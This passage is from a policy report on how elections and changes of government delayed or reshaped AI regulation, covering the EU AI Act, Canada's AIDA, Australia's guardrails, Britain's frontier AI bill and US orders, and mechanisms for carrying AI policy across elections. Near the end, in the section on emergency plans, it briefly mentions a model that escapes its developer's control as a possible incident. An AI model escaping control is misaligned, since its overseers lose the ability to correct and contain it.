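The study also covered rules that agencies had proposed on or after 1 June of an election year but had not finalized between the election and the inauguration. Some were finalized just before the election or just after the inauguration, and others never were. People had 72 days to comment on these rules, compared with 82 for other rules. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group contained only about 45 rules, so the study could have missed a modest reduction in comment time. Biden's unfinished proposal to make AI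 developers report on their largest models would belong in this group.

The study does not separately test rules that agencies both proposed after 1 June and finished before the inauguration, where any rush would be greatest. It includes them in the general midnight group, where long consultations on older proposals raise the average. Without the older proposals, the remaining midnight rules averaged roughly 75 days for comment, going by the study's rounded figures. That is close to the 79 days for rules finished at other times, so most agencies were probably not cutting consultation short, though the average could hide a few hurried rules.

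Balla and colleagues also left out interim final rules such as the AI Diffusion Rule, so their reassuring result does not cover rules issued without prior comment. O'Connell found that agencies' use of such rules had grown since the early 1980s, with increases in the first year of several presidencies. Balla and colleagues also did not examine whether agencies changed anything in response to comments. An agency could allow the full comment period and still have no time left to read the comments properly.

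These findings are consistent with the evidence of weaker economic analysis, because an agency can consult properly and still estimate costs badly. Balla and colleagues suggest that agencies protect comment periods because opponents can sue over inadequate consultation.

### Law-making cycles and caretaker periods

Parliaments also tend to pass more laws towards the end of a term, a pattern economists call a political legislation cycle. Francesco Lagona and Fabio Padovano found one in post-war Italy, in *The Political Legislation Cycle* (2008). They attribute it to members wanting voters to remember the benefits of new laws when they vote. Laszlo Kovats found a similar pattern in European Union law in *Do Elections Set the Pace?* (2009).

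These studies count laws, so they show when parliaments are busy but not whether an election speeds up or delays a particular bill. A rush of easy bills could take up the time a difficult one needs. The pattern may also be weaker where a prime minister can call an early election, since members cannot plan for a deadline they do not know. Australia's AI guardrails and Canada's AI bill each faced an election whose exact date was uncertain until a few weeks before the vote, while members of the European Parliament and the US Congress know years in advance when their terms end.

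Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of caretaker periods in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and none of the studies of midnight rules covers a parliamentary country. Researchers can easily find out how long a caretaker period lasted, but not how many decisions ministers put off, because official registers list only decisions that were made. They could at least compare the number of regulations made during caretaker periods with the number made in ordinary months, since all four countries publish regulations with their dates.

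In the best-known long caretaker period, Belgium went 541 days without a full government in 2010 and 2011. Its caretaker ministers chaired meetings of EU governments for six months, agreed a budget and joined the military intervention in Libya, with parliament's support. They did not settle the dispute over regional powers that had brought down the previous government. This fits the New Zealand rule that a caretaker government can act if it finds a majority. The case shows that the effect of a caretaker period varies, but one country's experience cannot show how much policy a typical caretaker period delays.

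### The EU AI Act and the June 2024 elections

The European Union's AI Act is the best example of an election speeding up an AI law. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on one text. Voters were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and the old one would hold its last full session that April.

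| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after three days of talks |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the act by 523 votes to 46 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| 6 to 9 June 2024 | European elections |
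| 1 August 2024 | The act comes into force |

Parliament took 26 months to settle its own position, but only six more to reach a deal with the governments. The election was one reason for the hurry, because without a deal that winter there would hardly have been time to finish the text and hold the final votes before April. Spain was also chairing the Council and wanted an agreement before its turn ended on 31 December, and the popularity of ChatGPT had put pressure on politicians to act.

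The act would not have lapsed automatically if negotiators had missed the date, because a Commission proposal survives a European election and the new Parliament can take up unfinished work. The negotiators risked a long delay and a less favourable Parliament, whereas the sponsors of Canada's C-27 lost their bill.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. Parliament and the member state governments had not agreed on it by the June 2024 European election, and in February 2025 the new Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive had less support than the AI Act from the start, which may have contributed more to its withdrawal than missing the election did.

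The deadline probably affected the rules on general-purpose models most. The 2021 proposal contained none, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Three weeks later the governments accepted binding duties for all such models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. In return, the act left much of the detail to a code of practice that experts would write after it passed. O'Connell describes a similar effect in American agencies, where an approaching handover can soften opposition from groups that would rather have some regulation than none.

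Leaving the detail until later gave companies little time to study the guidance meant to help them comply. The code was due by May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Officials also had just a few weeks to turn the political deal into a legal text, and a corrected version followed in April 2024, after Parliament had voted.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. They now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

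But the duties for high-risk systems were not written in a hurry. They had been in the proposal since 2021, as had the plan to rely on technical standards, which the EU has long used for product safety. Negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models at the last minute, yet those rules began to apply on time in August 2025. The deadline may have led negotiators to accept unrealistic starting dates, but standards bodies could have been late even if the act had passed at another time.

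The 2024 election also moved Parliament to the right, and the new Commission made reducing the regulatory burden on business a priority. Late standards gave the Commission a practical reason to amend the act, and the new majority in Parliament made a delay easier to pass.

Passing the act before the election slowed later changes to it but did not prevent them. The Commission, Parliament and national governments took eight months to postpone part of the act, which was already in force, and they kept most of the rest. The AI Liability Directive was still only a proposal, so the Commission could abandon it by listing it for withdrawal in its annual work programme.

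## How much of the delay elections explain

Caretaker periods explain very little of the delay to AI rules. In the main Australian, Canadian and British cases, they covered at most 8 per cent of the time between a government's proposal or promise and its outcome. Lapsed bills and changes of minister or president mattered more, but how much more depends on what governments would have done otherwise.

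No published study seems to attribute delays in AI policy to elections. The nearest academic work, *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), is about government agencies' use of AI rather than the timing of AI policy. It argues that when agencies use AI to run their procedures, a new government inherits those procedures and may learn how to get contested decisions through them.

### Counting the days

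Public dates still allow a rough comparison. The total for each policy runs from the day a government proposed, promised or issued it to the day its outcome became clear. The last two columns show how many days fell in a caretaker period and how many fell when a lapse, a change of office-holder or a government reorganisation could have delayed the policy.

| Policy | Start and outcome | Total days | Caretaker days | Days of other interruption |
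|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Proposed 5 September 2024; on hold 2 December 2025 | 453 | 38 (8%) | 8, before the new ministry took office |
| Canada's AIDA | Introduced 16 June 2022; lapsed 6 January 2025 | 935 | 0 | 0 before the lapse |
| Britain's frontier AI bill | Labour elected 4 July 2024; minister rejects compulsory testing 6 December 2026 | 885 | 0 | 81 (9%), from Starmer's resignation to 11 September 2026 |
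| Biden's main AI order | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 | No caretaker period | 0, because Trump revoked it on his first day |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Announced 13 January 2025; withdrawn 13 May 2025 | 120 | No caretaker period | 113 (94%), under the new president |

The American totals show how long each measure lasted, because Biden had issued both before Trump took office. New Zealand has no row because its government had not proposed any AI rules.

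Counting days works poorly for Canada, where the counts are zero because the lapse ended AIDA instead of delaying it. Ministers had still not introduced a successor bill 700 days later, on 7 December 2026. Before the lapse, the committee had also gone 102 days without meeting on the bill, and no election or change of minister explains that gap.

Counting days can also exaggerate an election's effect. Lord Holmes's private member's bill on AI lapsed when the British Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and he reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, according to the law firm Kennedys. The election therefore delayed the bill by 278 days, but it had little chance of becoming law in either parliament.

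The British figure of 81 days ends on 11 September because ministers admitted then that they had still not placed parts of the old technology department. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Extending the count to the end of October gives 131 days, or 15 per cent of the total. But Labour had made its promise 718 days before Starmer resigned, and the King's Speech had left out an AI bill 40 days before his resignation.

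An election abroad may have delayed the British bill more than anything at home did. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the six-month postponement to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. That is about a fifth of the 885 days, but the government might have missed the earlier date anyway.

### How the Australian share changes

The *Home Affairs submission* confirms that the Australian proposals paper came out on 5 September 2024. The government published the National AI Plan, which replaced the paper, 453 days later.

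The 2025 caretaker period lasted at most 38 days, or 8 per cent of the delay. Albanese called the election on 28 March, and the result was clear by 5 May at the latest. Under the official guidance, the caretaker period ends for a returned government once the result is clear, "regardless of any pending cabinet reshuffle", as Conventus Law (2016), a legal publisher, puts it. Counting until the cabinet took office on 13 May (Newsday, 2025) would slightly overstate the period, at 46 days, or 10 per cent of the delay.

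The other 415 days break down as follows:

- 204 days passed between the proposals paper and the start of the caretaker period.
- 8 days passed between the end of the caretaker period and the swearing-in of the new ministers.
- 203 days passed under the new minister, Tim Ayres, before the government put the guardrails on hold.

The election would account for more of the delay if it affected decisions before the caretaker period began. If ministers avoided a decision from 1 January 2025 because a vote was coming, that would add 86 days and bring the total, including the wait for new ministers, to 132 days, or 29 per cent of the delay. They may have done so, but there is no evidence of it.

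The election plausibly explains at most 249 days of the delay, or 55 per cent. This counts every day after 28 March, because the reshuffle that followed the election removed the guardrails' main supporter, Ed Husic. The figure is right only if Husic would have got the guardrails approved had he stayed, and he had not won agreement to an AI act while he was minister.

### Cases that separate the causes

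The Australian case shows that a government can abandon an AI plan after winning re-election. Labor held 78 seats in the lower house before the vote and expected at least 92 afterwards, according to Newsday, so neither a defeat nor a loss of seats can explain why it dropped its planned AI guardrails.

Britain replaced its prime minister without an election, and the government's position on AI legislation barely changed. On 16 July 2026, four days before the handover, a minister told the House of Lords that "we will legislate where we need to" and that rules for each sector worked best. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. One peer asked whether the incoming prime minister supported this approach, but the minister answered only the peer's questions about regulators' powers and resources. On 12 October, twelve weeks after the handover, Narayan promised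 to "legislate wherever necessary".

In the same speech, he argued that laws need institutions to enforce them. His example was nineteenth-century factory law, which did little for child workers until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833. This suggests that the government's reluctance came partly from a settled view about how to regulate AI, which the AI minister kept through the handover.

In the United States, the change of president clearly mattered. Trump had pledged during the campaign to rescind Biden's order, and just after the vote the Associated Press' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* quoted a campaigner who was worried about that pledge. He revoked the order within hours of taking office but took 113 days to abandon the chip rule. The same president opposed both, so the election result cannot explain the gap. Revoking the order took only his signature, while his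 officials had time to argue about the chip rule because it did not bind exporters until 15 May.

### Lobbying, Washington, weak drafts and low priority

**Industry lobbying** is well documented, but it was already under way before most of the decisions it might explain. Nvidia and Oracle objected to the chip rule under Biden without success, then got the result they wanted under Trump. Australian technology companies had opposed the guardrails since 2024 but got their way only after the minister changed. In both cases, the new office-holder may have been more receptive to the companies. But lobbying can also succeed without an election, as Nvidia's did when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

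The evidence that pressure from Washington delayed AI policy is strongest in Britain. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported concerns that the delay was meant to please the Trump administration, including comments by the chair of the Commons science committee about criticism of AI regulation from JD Vance, the US vice-president, and Elon Musk. In Australia, the only evidence is that the timing fits.

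American pressure cannot explain why Canada's bill stalled. The committee last met on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 26 September 2024, nearly six weeks before the US election, when the Biden administration was itself trying to make AI developers report on their largest models. American pressure might help explain why the Carney government did not revive the act in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of that.

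Doubts about the drafts explain the Canadian delay best. The government rewrote AIDA while the committee was studying it, and critics asked for changes throughout. The evidence on Britain conflicts. One source cited by Computing said there were "no hard proposals" in early 2025, but another suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas and that ministers were reluctant to introduce it. If the second source was right, drafting problems cannot explain the first delay.

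The British government later had a more serious problem with copyright. In the July 2026 debate, the minister admitted that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry had supported the government's earlier proposals. In Australia, officials had identified drawbacks in all three kinds of law they were considering, and the Productivity Commission then advised a pause. The commission's advice may have changed ministers' minds or given them a reason to do what they already preferred.

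**Low priority** fits all three parliamentary cases, because each government passed or revived other technology rules in the meantime. Canada's Liberals brought back rules on privacy and online harms but not on AI in general. Britain passed its data bill. White & Case's *Year in Review* (2025), a law firm's summary of Australian technology law, lists the abandoned guardrails alongside a social media ban for under-16s, new industry codes for online services and the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act. So the Australian government was still willing to regulate technology companies, many of them American, in the year it dropped the guardrails.

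This explanation overlaps with the others, because ministers tend to give low priority to bills that they doubt or that powerful companies oppose. Their priorities also changed without elections. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had said he needed persuading to appoint a cabinet minister for AI. By 30 November he was calling for global action on AI, after a cyberattack that probably used AI tools hit the Department for Work and Pensions. In Australia, the breach of a health portal brought back mandatory rules for frontier AI under the same party and ministers.

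### Effects other than delay

Elections can also change a rule's content and form. The two best-documented cases of rushed rules are the EU's AI Act and the AI Diffusion Rule. In both cases, officials later had to correct the text or clarify its effects.

Vague drafting is just as well documented, but its connection to elections is mostly conjecture. AIDA, introduced in June 2022, left the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations, although no election was due for more than three years. The Carney government's online safety bill, introduced in June 2026, left 50 decisions for later, and the next scheduled election was again more than three years away.

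Governments also used voluntary agreements where they had promised or considered binding rules, but there is little proof that elections were the reason. Trump's accord with six AI companies came 35 days before the midterms, but it also followed two security measures. Britain's testing agreements stayed voluntary because the bill to make them binding never appeared, and there was no general election during that period. Australia's voluntary standard was meant to prepare companies for mandatory rules that the government then dropped.

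Companies may put off compliance until they know who will govern, but this is the least certain of these effects. After November 2024, American developers had a reason not to spend much on preparing for Biden's reporting rule, but no survey or company document seems to show that any of them held back. And when the British bill slipped to 2026 at the earliest, Chambers and Partners' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* suggested that company lawyers use the extra time to prepare.

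### AI laws that came through an election

The five policies in the table all failed, so they give a one-sided picture. For comparison, Australia's attorney general, Mark Dreyfus, introduced a privacy bill a week after Husic published the guardrails. Hawker Britton's *Albanese Second Term Ministry* (2025) lists both men among the ministers who lost their posts after the election. *Weekly Wrap Up* (2025), from the lobbying firm GRACosway, reported that Labor's factions removed them to make way for two other members, which makes it less likely that Husic lost his job over AI.

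Parliament had passed Dreyfus's bill in November 2024, and it remained law after his departure. Its requirement that companies disclose automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). The government had planned further privacy reforms but had not put them to Parliament before the vote. When the National AI Plan came out in the December after the vote, the deputy opposition leader, Ted O'Brien, complained that it contained no Privacy Act reforms, according to Johnson. Passing a law before the election seems to have mattered more than keeping the minister who wrote it, but the bill was also the less contentious part of the privacy programme.

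South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026 despite a larger political upheaval. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and the opposition won the presidency in June 2025. This is an imperfect test of whether a change of government causes delay, because the party that won the presidency already had a majority in the assembly that passed the law. Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, less than eight weeks before an election for its upper house, and kept it when the prime minister changed that autumn.

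Bello y Villarino and Fraser describe the new AI laws in Australia's region as mainly giving governments powers to respond when they think it necessary. A new government can easily keep such a law because it can decide how much to use the powers. The EU's AI Act imposed more detailed duties. It survived the 2024 election, but the new Commission and Parliament later postponed some of those duties.

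The best estimate of the delay that a lapse alone can cause comes from bills that lapsed at an election but came back because the new legislature still wanted them. The American Take It Down Act became law about five months later than it might have. Britain's data bill had nearly passed when Parliament dissolved in May 2024, and its successor became law 385 days later. Canada's Liberals took seventeen months just to reintroduce their privacy bill after the 2025 prorogation.

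### Limits of the comparison

With so few cases, one unusual event can change the result, and so can the choice of starting date. The Australian government had decided in January 2024 that voluntary commitments were not enough. Counting from then gives about 685 days, which reduces the caretaker period's share to under 6 per cent. Choosing a different outcome would similarly change the British total, since the promised bill had missed two King's Speeches before a minister ruled out compulsory testing.

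Nobody can observe what would have happened without an election. Husic might have lost the argument in cabinet anyway, and Canadian MPs might have dropped AIDA in the spring of 2025 even if Parliament had returned. Cabinet papers could settle some of these questions, but governments normally keep the papers secret for decades.

Australia's planned frontier AI law may provide a better test. Ministers have promised legislation in 2027, and the next election will probably take place by May 2028. Researchers could record the government's timetable and the parties' positions before the campaign starts, then compare them with what happens afterwards.

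## Ways to carry AI policy across an election, and the case against them

A government that wants its AI policy to outlast an election can make it easy for its successors to resume the work, for example through a procedure for reviving bills. It can also make the policy hard to abandon by writing it into law, assigning it to officials whom new ministers cannot dismiss, or promising it to other countries. Critics object mainly to the second approach.

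### Reviving a lapsed bill

In Britain, a minister can ask MPs to carry a government bill over from one session of parliament to the next, where it resumes at the stage it had reached. The House of Commons made the procedure permanent in 2004. The Institute for Government's *What happens to legislation when Parliament is prorogued?* explains that carrying bills over saves MPs from repeating their scrutiny. Under the rule reproduced in UK Parliament's *Carry-over of bills*, MPs vote on the request without debate if the minister makes it on the day they first approve the bill in principle. Otherwise they can debate it for up to an hour and a half.

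According to UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session*, MPs can carry over only government bills that began in the Commons, and each bill only once. A carried-over bill lapses twelve months after its introduction unless MPs extend the deadline. For government bills that began in the Lords, peers can pass a one-off motion to carry them over.

Ministers treat carrying a bill over as routine. Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Carry-over)* records that in April 2026 a justice minister called the motion to carry over that bill "purely procedural". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was carried over at the same prorogation, so by October it was far enough through the Lords for Andy Burnham's ministers to add their clause on AI security. If it had started again in May, it might still have been in the Commons, where MPs would have had more time to examine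 the clause.

Neither house of Parliament allows an ordinary public bill to be carried over a dissolution, according to the UK government's *Carrying Over Bills* (2024). An earlier edition attributes this to constitutional principle. Carry-over therefore could not have saved the data protection bill or Lord Holmes's AI bill when Parliament dissolved in May 2024.

Canadian MPs can restore a bill after prorogation by unanimous consent or by passing a government motion. In a 2004 ruling, Speaker Peter Milliken called this "not uncommon" (House of Commons of Canada, *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001*). The motion he was ruling on required a bill to come back in the same form. The Senate has no provision for reinstating bills, according to Courthouse Libraries BC, so senators have to start again on any bill that had already reached them.

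If Canada's Parliament had returned on 24 March 2025 as planned, MPs could have sent Bill C-27 back to the industry committee with a single motion. But the motion would have revived the 2022 text, which ministers had already decided to rewrite, and the committee would have resumed the same arguments about it.

In New Zealand, a newly elected House of Representatives can vote to reinstate bills from the previous parliament at the stage they had reached. With such a rule, Britain's new Labour government could have resumed the data protection bill in the Lords in July 2024 and added its deepfake offence by amendment. Instead it had to start again with a new bill.

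A reinstatement vote helps only if the new majority wants the bill, and Canada's Liberals probably would not have revived AIDA after they won in April 2025. The New Zealand procedure is easy to defend on democratic grounds because the newly elected members decide whether to reinstate a bill. But they may be voting to skip stages of a bill that many of them have never debated.

### Laws that start after the election

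A legislature can pass a law before an election with duties that begin afterwards. Australia did this with its requirement that companies disclose automated decisions. If parliament had passed an act containing the AI guardrails before the 2025 campaign, with a start date in 2027, Tim Ayres could not have put them on hold without taking an amending bill through both houses.

How secure a start date is depends on the document that sets it. Biden's officials set the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in a regulation, and Trump's officials told their staff not to enforce the rule. A date in a statute is harder to move, but legislators in Colorado and the European Union have both moved one.

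A long delay before a law takes effect can also weaken it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three frontier AI bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December and judged the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

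Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly. The electoral calendar adds another problem. If the bill becomes law after about 20 July 2027, its main duties will begin after the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. Companies would then have no experience of complying, and the new administration would find the law easier to drop than one already in operation.

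### Putting AI institutes into law

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could turn the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 because no act of Congress had created it. On 25 June 2026 a House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Officials would have 60 days to set it up (House Science Committee, 2026).

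The vote was 29 to 0. Members also gave the centre new tasks, including developing standards for AI agents and assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research, according to the House Science Committee's official record. If such a law had been in force in 2025, Lutnick could not have changed the name or dropped a listed task without Congress. He could still have chosen the centre's leaders and decided which tasks came first.

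A statute would not guarantee the centre's money either. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still decides the sum each year, so a hostile majority could keep the centre in law while leaving it too small to test anything. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, compared with the at most $10 million Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew that amendment, and another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts, because nobody yet knew the right figures.

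The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. The ideas behind it have already carried over from the previous Congress, when Obernolte helped lead the bipartisan task force whose recommendations it builds on, according to MeriTalk.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which Burnham moved to the Cabinet Office, also has no statutory basis. Dunlop points out that most of the abolished department's work went back to where it had been before 2023. An act could have fixed the institute's functions and given it the legal right to access models, which it lacks. It would have done less to keep the institute in one department, since prime ministers expect to arrange departments as they like. An institute whose tasks are set out in an act may also have to wait for Parliament to change them when the risks change.

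### Independent regulators and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Legislatures have long tried to keep regulation steady by giving it to officials whom a new government cannot dismiss at will. The five commissioners of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, serve seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Many proposals for an American AI regulator followed this model. In 2023 industry leaders repeatedly endorsed creating an independent body to license AI developers (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*).

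In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the three legal grounds for dismissing a commissioner, and instead told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal.

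The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasoned that voters cannot fairly hold a president responsible for what officials do if the president cannot dismiss them. In the majority's view, the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who has to use it through other officials. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The Court counted all of this as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to remove the commissioners at will.

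Slaughter replied that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it created agencies insulated from the president. The majority answered that this insulation was the problem, and doubted that it had produced neutral experts, since officials free of the president often become more dependent on Congress.

Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenting justices, objected that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice. She noted that the Constitution does not mention the removal of officials, and asked why only the Federal Reserve should be exempt. The Court had upheld the protection of the central bank's governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook* because of the bank's distinct history.

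The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to extend to dozens of similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials whom department heads appoint from removal without cause. This could matter for AI because the director of a testing centre inside the Commerce Department might be such an official.

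Congress has other ways to restrain a president's control of a commission:

- It can require a minimum number of members to be present, so that the Senate could stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members.
- It can require a supermajority, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree.
- It can take powers back from an agency, although Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that a president would veto such a bill.

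Quorum and supermajority requirements make it easier for members of a commission to block a decision than to make one. They could stop a new president's appointees from quickly repealing an AI rule, but they could also stop the commission from responding to a dangerous model.

The harm to AI policy from ending commissioners' removal protections depends on how well those protections worked. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* presents research finding that they historically had no practical effect on agencies, because political norms already restrained presidents. Jamison (2026) adds in *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment* that merger enforcement and communications policy changed sharply between administrations even when commissioners had protection.

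Independence may once have affected when agencies issued rules, since Miller and Pérez found no clear surge of major rules from independent agencies before a handover. If new presidents now replace commissioners at once, those agencies may start to rush out rules then, as other agencies do. An article in Lawfare treats the FTC's claim that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws as an early sign of how the ruling may change the commission.

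All three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The ruling does not apply in other countries. Australia has not yet published the bill for its AI safety regulator, so its parliament could still give the regulator's head a fixed term and protection from dismissal. But an independent regulator would not have saved the guardrails or AIDA, because it would have had nothing to enforce until parliament passed the law.

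### Outside auditors

Since the ruling, some writers have proposed putting part of AI oversight outside government. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes that the federal testing centre and competing private auditors measure what AI systems can do, and that elected politicians decide what to do about it. Auditors who did the work well would keep it no matter who won the White House. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, so he has an interest in its success.

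Wilf-Townsend takes a similar position with more reservations. A president can dismiss an agency head by letter, but a government might have to follow a formal process to end an auditor's long contract. Outside experts could also help the public judge official claims. In June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice the company had to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Outsiders could not weigh the government's undisclosed evidence against the company's defence of its own product.

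Auditors have an incentive to go easy on companies that choose and pay them. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, in which auditors in that position systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI audit law would have to copy those safeguards to get the same benefit.

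The auditors could still depend on the government in office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the federal centre would license the organisations that audit large developers. A new commerce secretary could then influence the auditors by changing who runs the centre. Freedman expects an auditor's reputation to protect its findings, but his design doesn't oblige a president to act on them.

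State law is harder to undo after an election. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices. A new president cannot revoke that requirement, although Congress could override it.

### Finishing rules before the review window

American agencies can protect a regulation from the Congressional Review Act by finishing it before the look-back period begins. The Commerce Department had about nine and a half months after Biden signed his AI order to finish its reporting rule, but it missed the August 2024 cut-off.

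Trump's officials would have had to go through the normal steps to repeal a finished rule, but those steps have since become quicker. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the White House told agencies they could repeal "facially unlawful" rules without taking public comments. The White House also cut its maximum review time for such repeals from 120 days to 14. Courts may reject some repeals made this way. An administration can also leave a rule in the code and decline to enforce it, as Trump's did with the Diffusion Rule.

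To finish by August 2024, the Commerce Department would have had to settle technical definitions with less evidence and probably a shorter comment period. That might have been worthwhile for a rule that only collected information, since officials could have corrected the definitions later. It would have been riskier for a rule as complicated as the Diffusion Rule.

### Talks with the opposition

Before a British general election, senior officials hold confidential access talks with opposition parties. Officials can ask how a policy would work but do not normally advise on it. Before Labour's victory in 1997, the head of the education department, Michael Bichard, met David Blunkett, its future minister. According to the Institute for Government's *How the civil service prepares for a general election*, the department used the talks to prepare for Labour's literacy strategy and for the arrangements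 it would need for the first blind minister.

For AI, such talks could cover which testing agreements are about to expire, what officials have learned from recent models and what a promised bill would need. They cannot make up for policy work the party has not done. Labour had six months of talks before the 2024 election but, by one account, still had no firm proposals for its AI bill seven months after the vote.

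Early elections, as in 2017 and 2019, leave officials little time for talks. Even when there is time, the information may not reach the minister. A former head of the Treasury told the Institute for Government that officials had written about 300 pages of briefing for Gordon Brown in 1997, and suspected that Brown had read almost none of it.

Talks might have helped more in the American handover. Biden's officials could have asked Trump's team which parts of the chip rule it would keep, and issued those separately. But such talks may let a government's rivals shape a decision before they have any responsibility for it. This drawback is greatest before the vote, because the opposition may not win.

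### An agreed plan for emergencies

New Zealand's caretaker rules tell ministers to defer, make a temporary arrangement or consult, but they do not mention AI. No country among the five seems to have published a plan for an AI emergency during a caretaker period. The government and the main opposition parties could agree one before the campaign. It would need to settle

- which incidents it covers, such as an AI-enabled attack on hospitals or a model that escapes its developer's control;
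- whom ministers must call, including smaller parties that may hold the balance of power;
- which people outside government already have clearance to see secret intelligence;
- which steps ministers may take at once, and when those steps expire.

In the imagined attack ten days after New Zealand's vote, such a plan would have saved Christopher Luxon from having to decide whom to call while hospitals were offline. It would also have made it harder for coalition negotiators to use the emergency as leverage, because the parties would have accepted the procedure before they knew who would need it.

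A plan agreed between parties cannot create legal powers, such as the authority to stop a company from running a model. The parties may also disagree about whether an incident meets the plan's definition of an emergency. A wide definition lets ministers present new policy as an emergency response during a campaign, while a narrow one may not cover the incident that occurs.

### Promises to other countries

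An international agreement still commits a country after its government changes. EU law is the strongest example. A new government in one member state cannot repeal the AI Act, because changing it takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the other governments. The EU took eight months to postpone part of the act.

Agreements outside the EU are usually easier to leave. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice as the presidency changed party. Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but a country must also ratify a treaty before it is obliged to carry it out. Burnham's Manchester Compact would start from voluntary cooperation by companies, so a later British government could let it fade without formally withdrawing.

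Peter Kyle might have found it easier to introduce his bill after Trump's victory if Britain had already had an agreement with the United States on testing before release. But Trump could have withdrawn from the agreement, leaving ministers with the same choice. The democratic objection to a treaty is also stronger than to an ordinary law, because ministers negotiate treaties in private and parliaments seldom get to change the text.

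### The case for insulation

AI companies release new models every few months, but Canada's Bill C-27 spent two and a half years in the Commons without passing. If each election restarts the work, rules may never catch up with the systems they are meant to govern. Interruptions also leave periods when nobody is clearly responsible, as in Britain in the summer of 2026.

The other main argument is that companies may not trust a government's promises. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may sincerely promise companies a stable policy, then want to change it once they have invested. Companies expect this and invest less. The government would do better if it could make a commitment it could not easily reverse, for example by delegating decisions to an independent body.

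Jamison applies this to a company deciding whether to spend $15 billion on data centres. If its directors expect the rules to change with every election, they will delay the investment or demand higher returns. AI safety rules create a similar problem, because a company that pays for testing and record-keeping loses out to its competitors if the next government drops the duty. It may therefore wait, and ministers may cite the industry's lack of preparation as a reason to postpone the rules. This is plausible, but no survey seems to show that AI developers held back for this reason.

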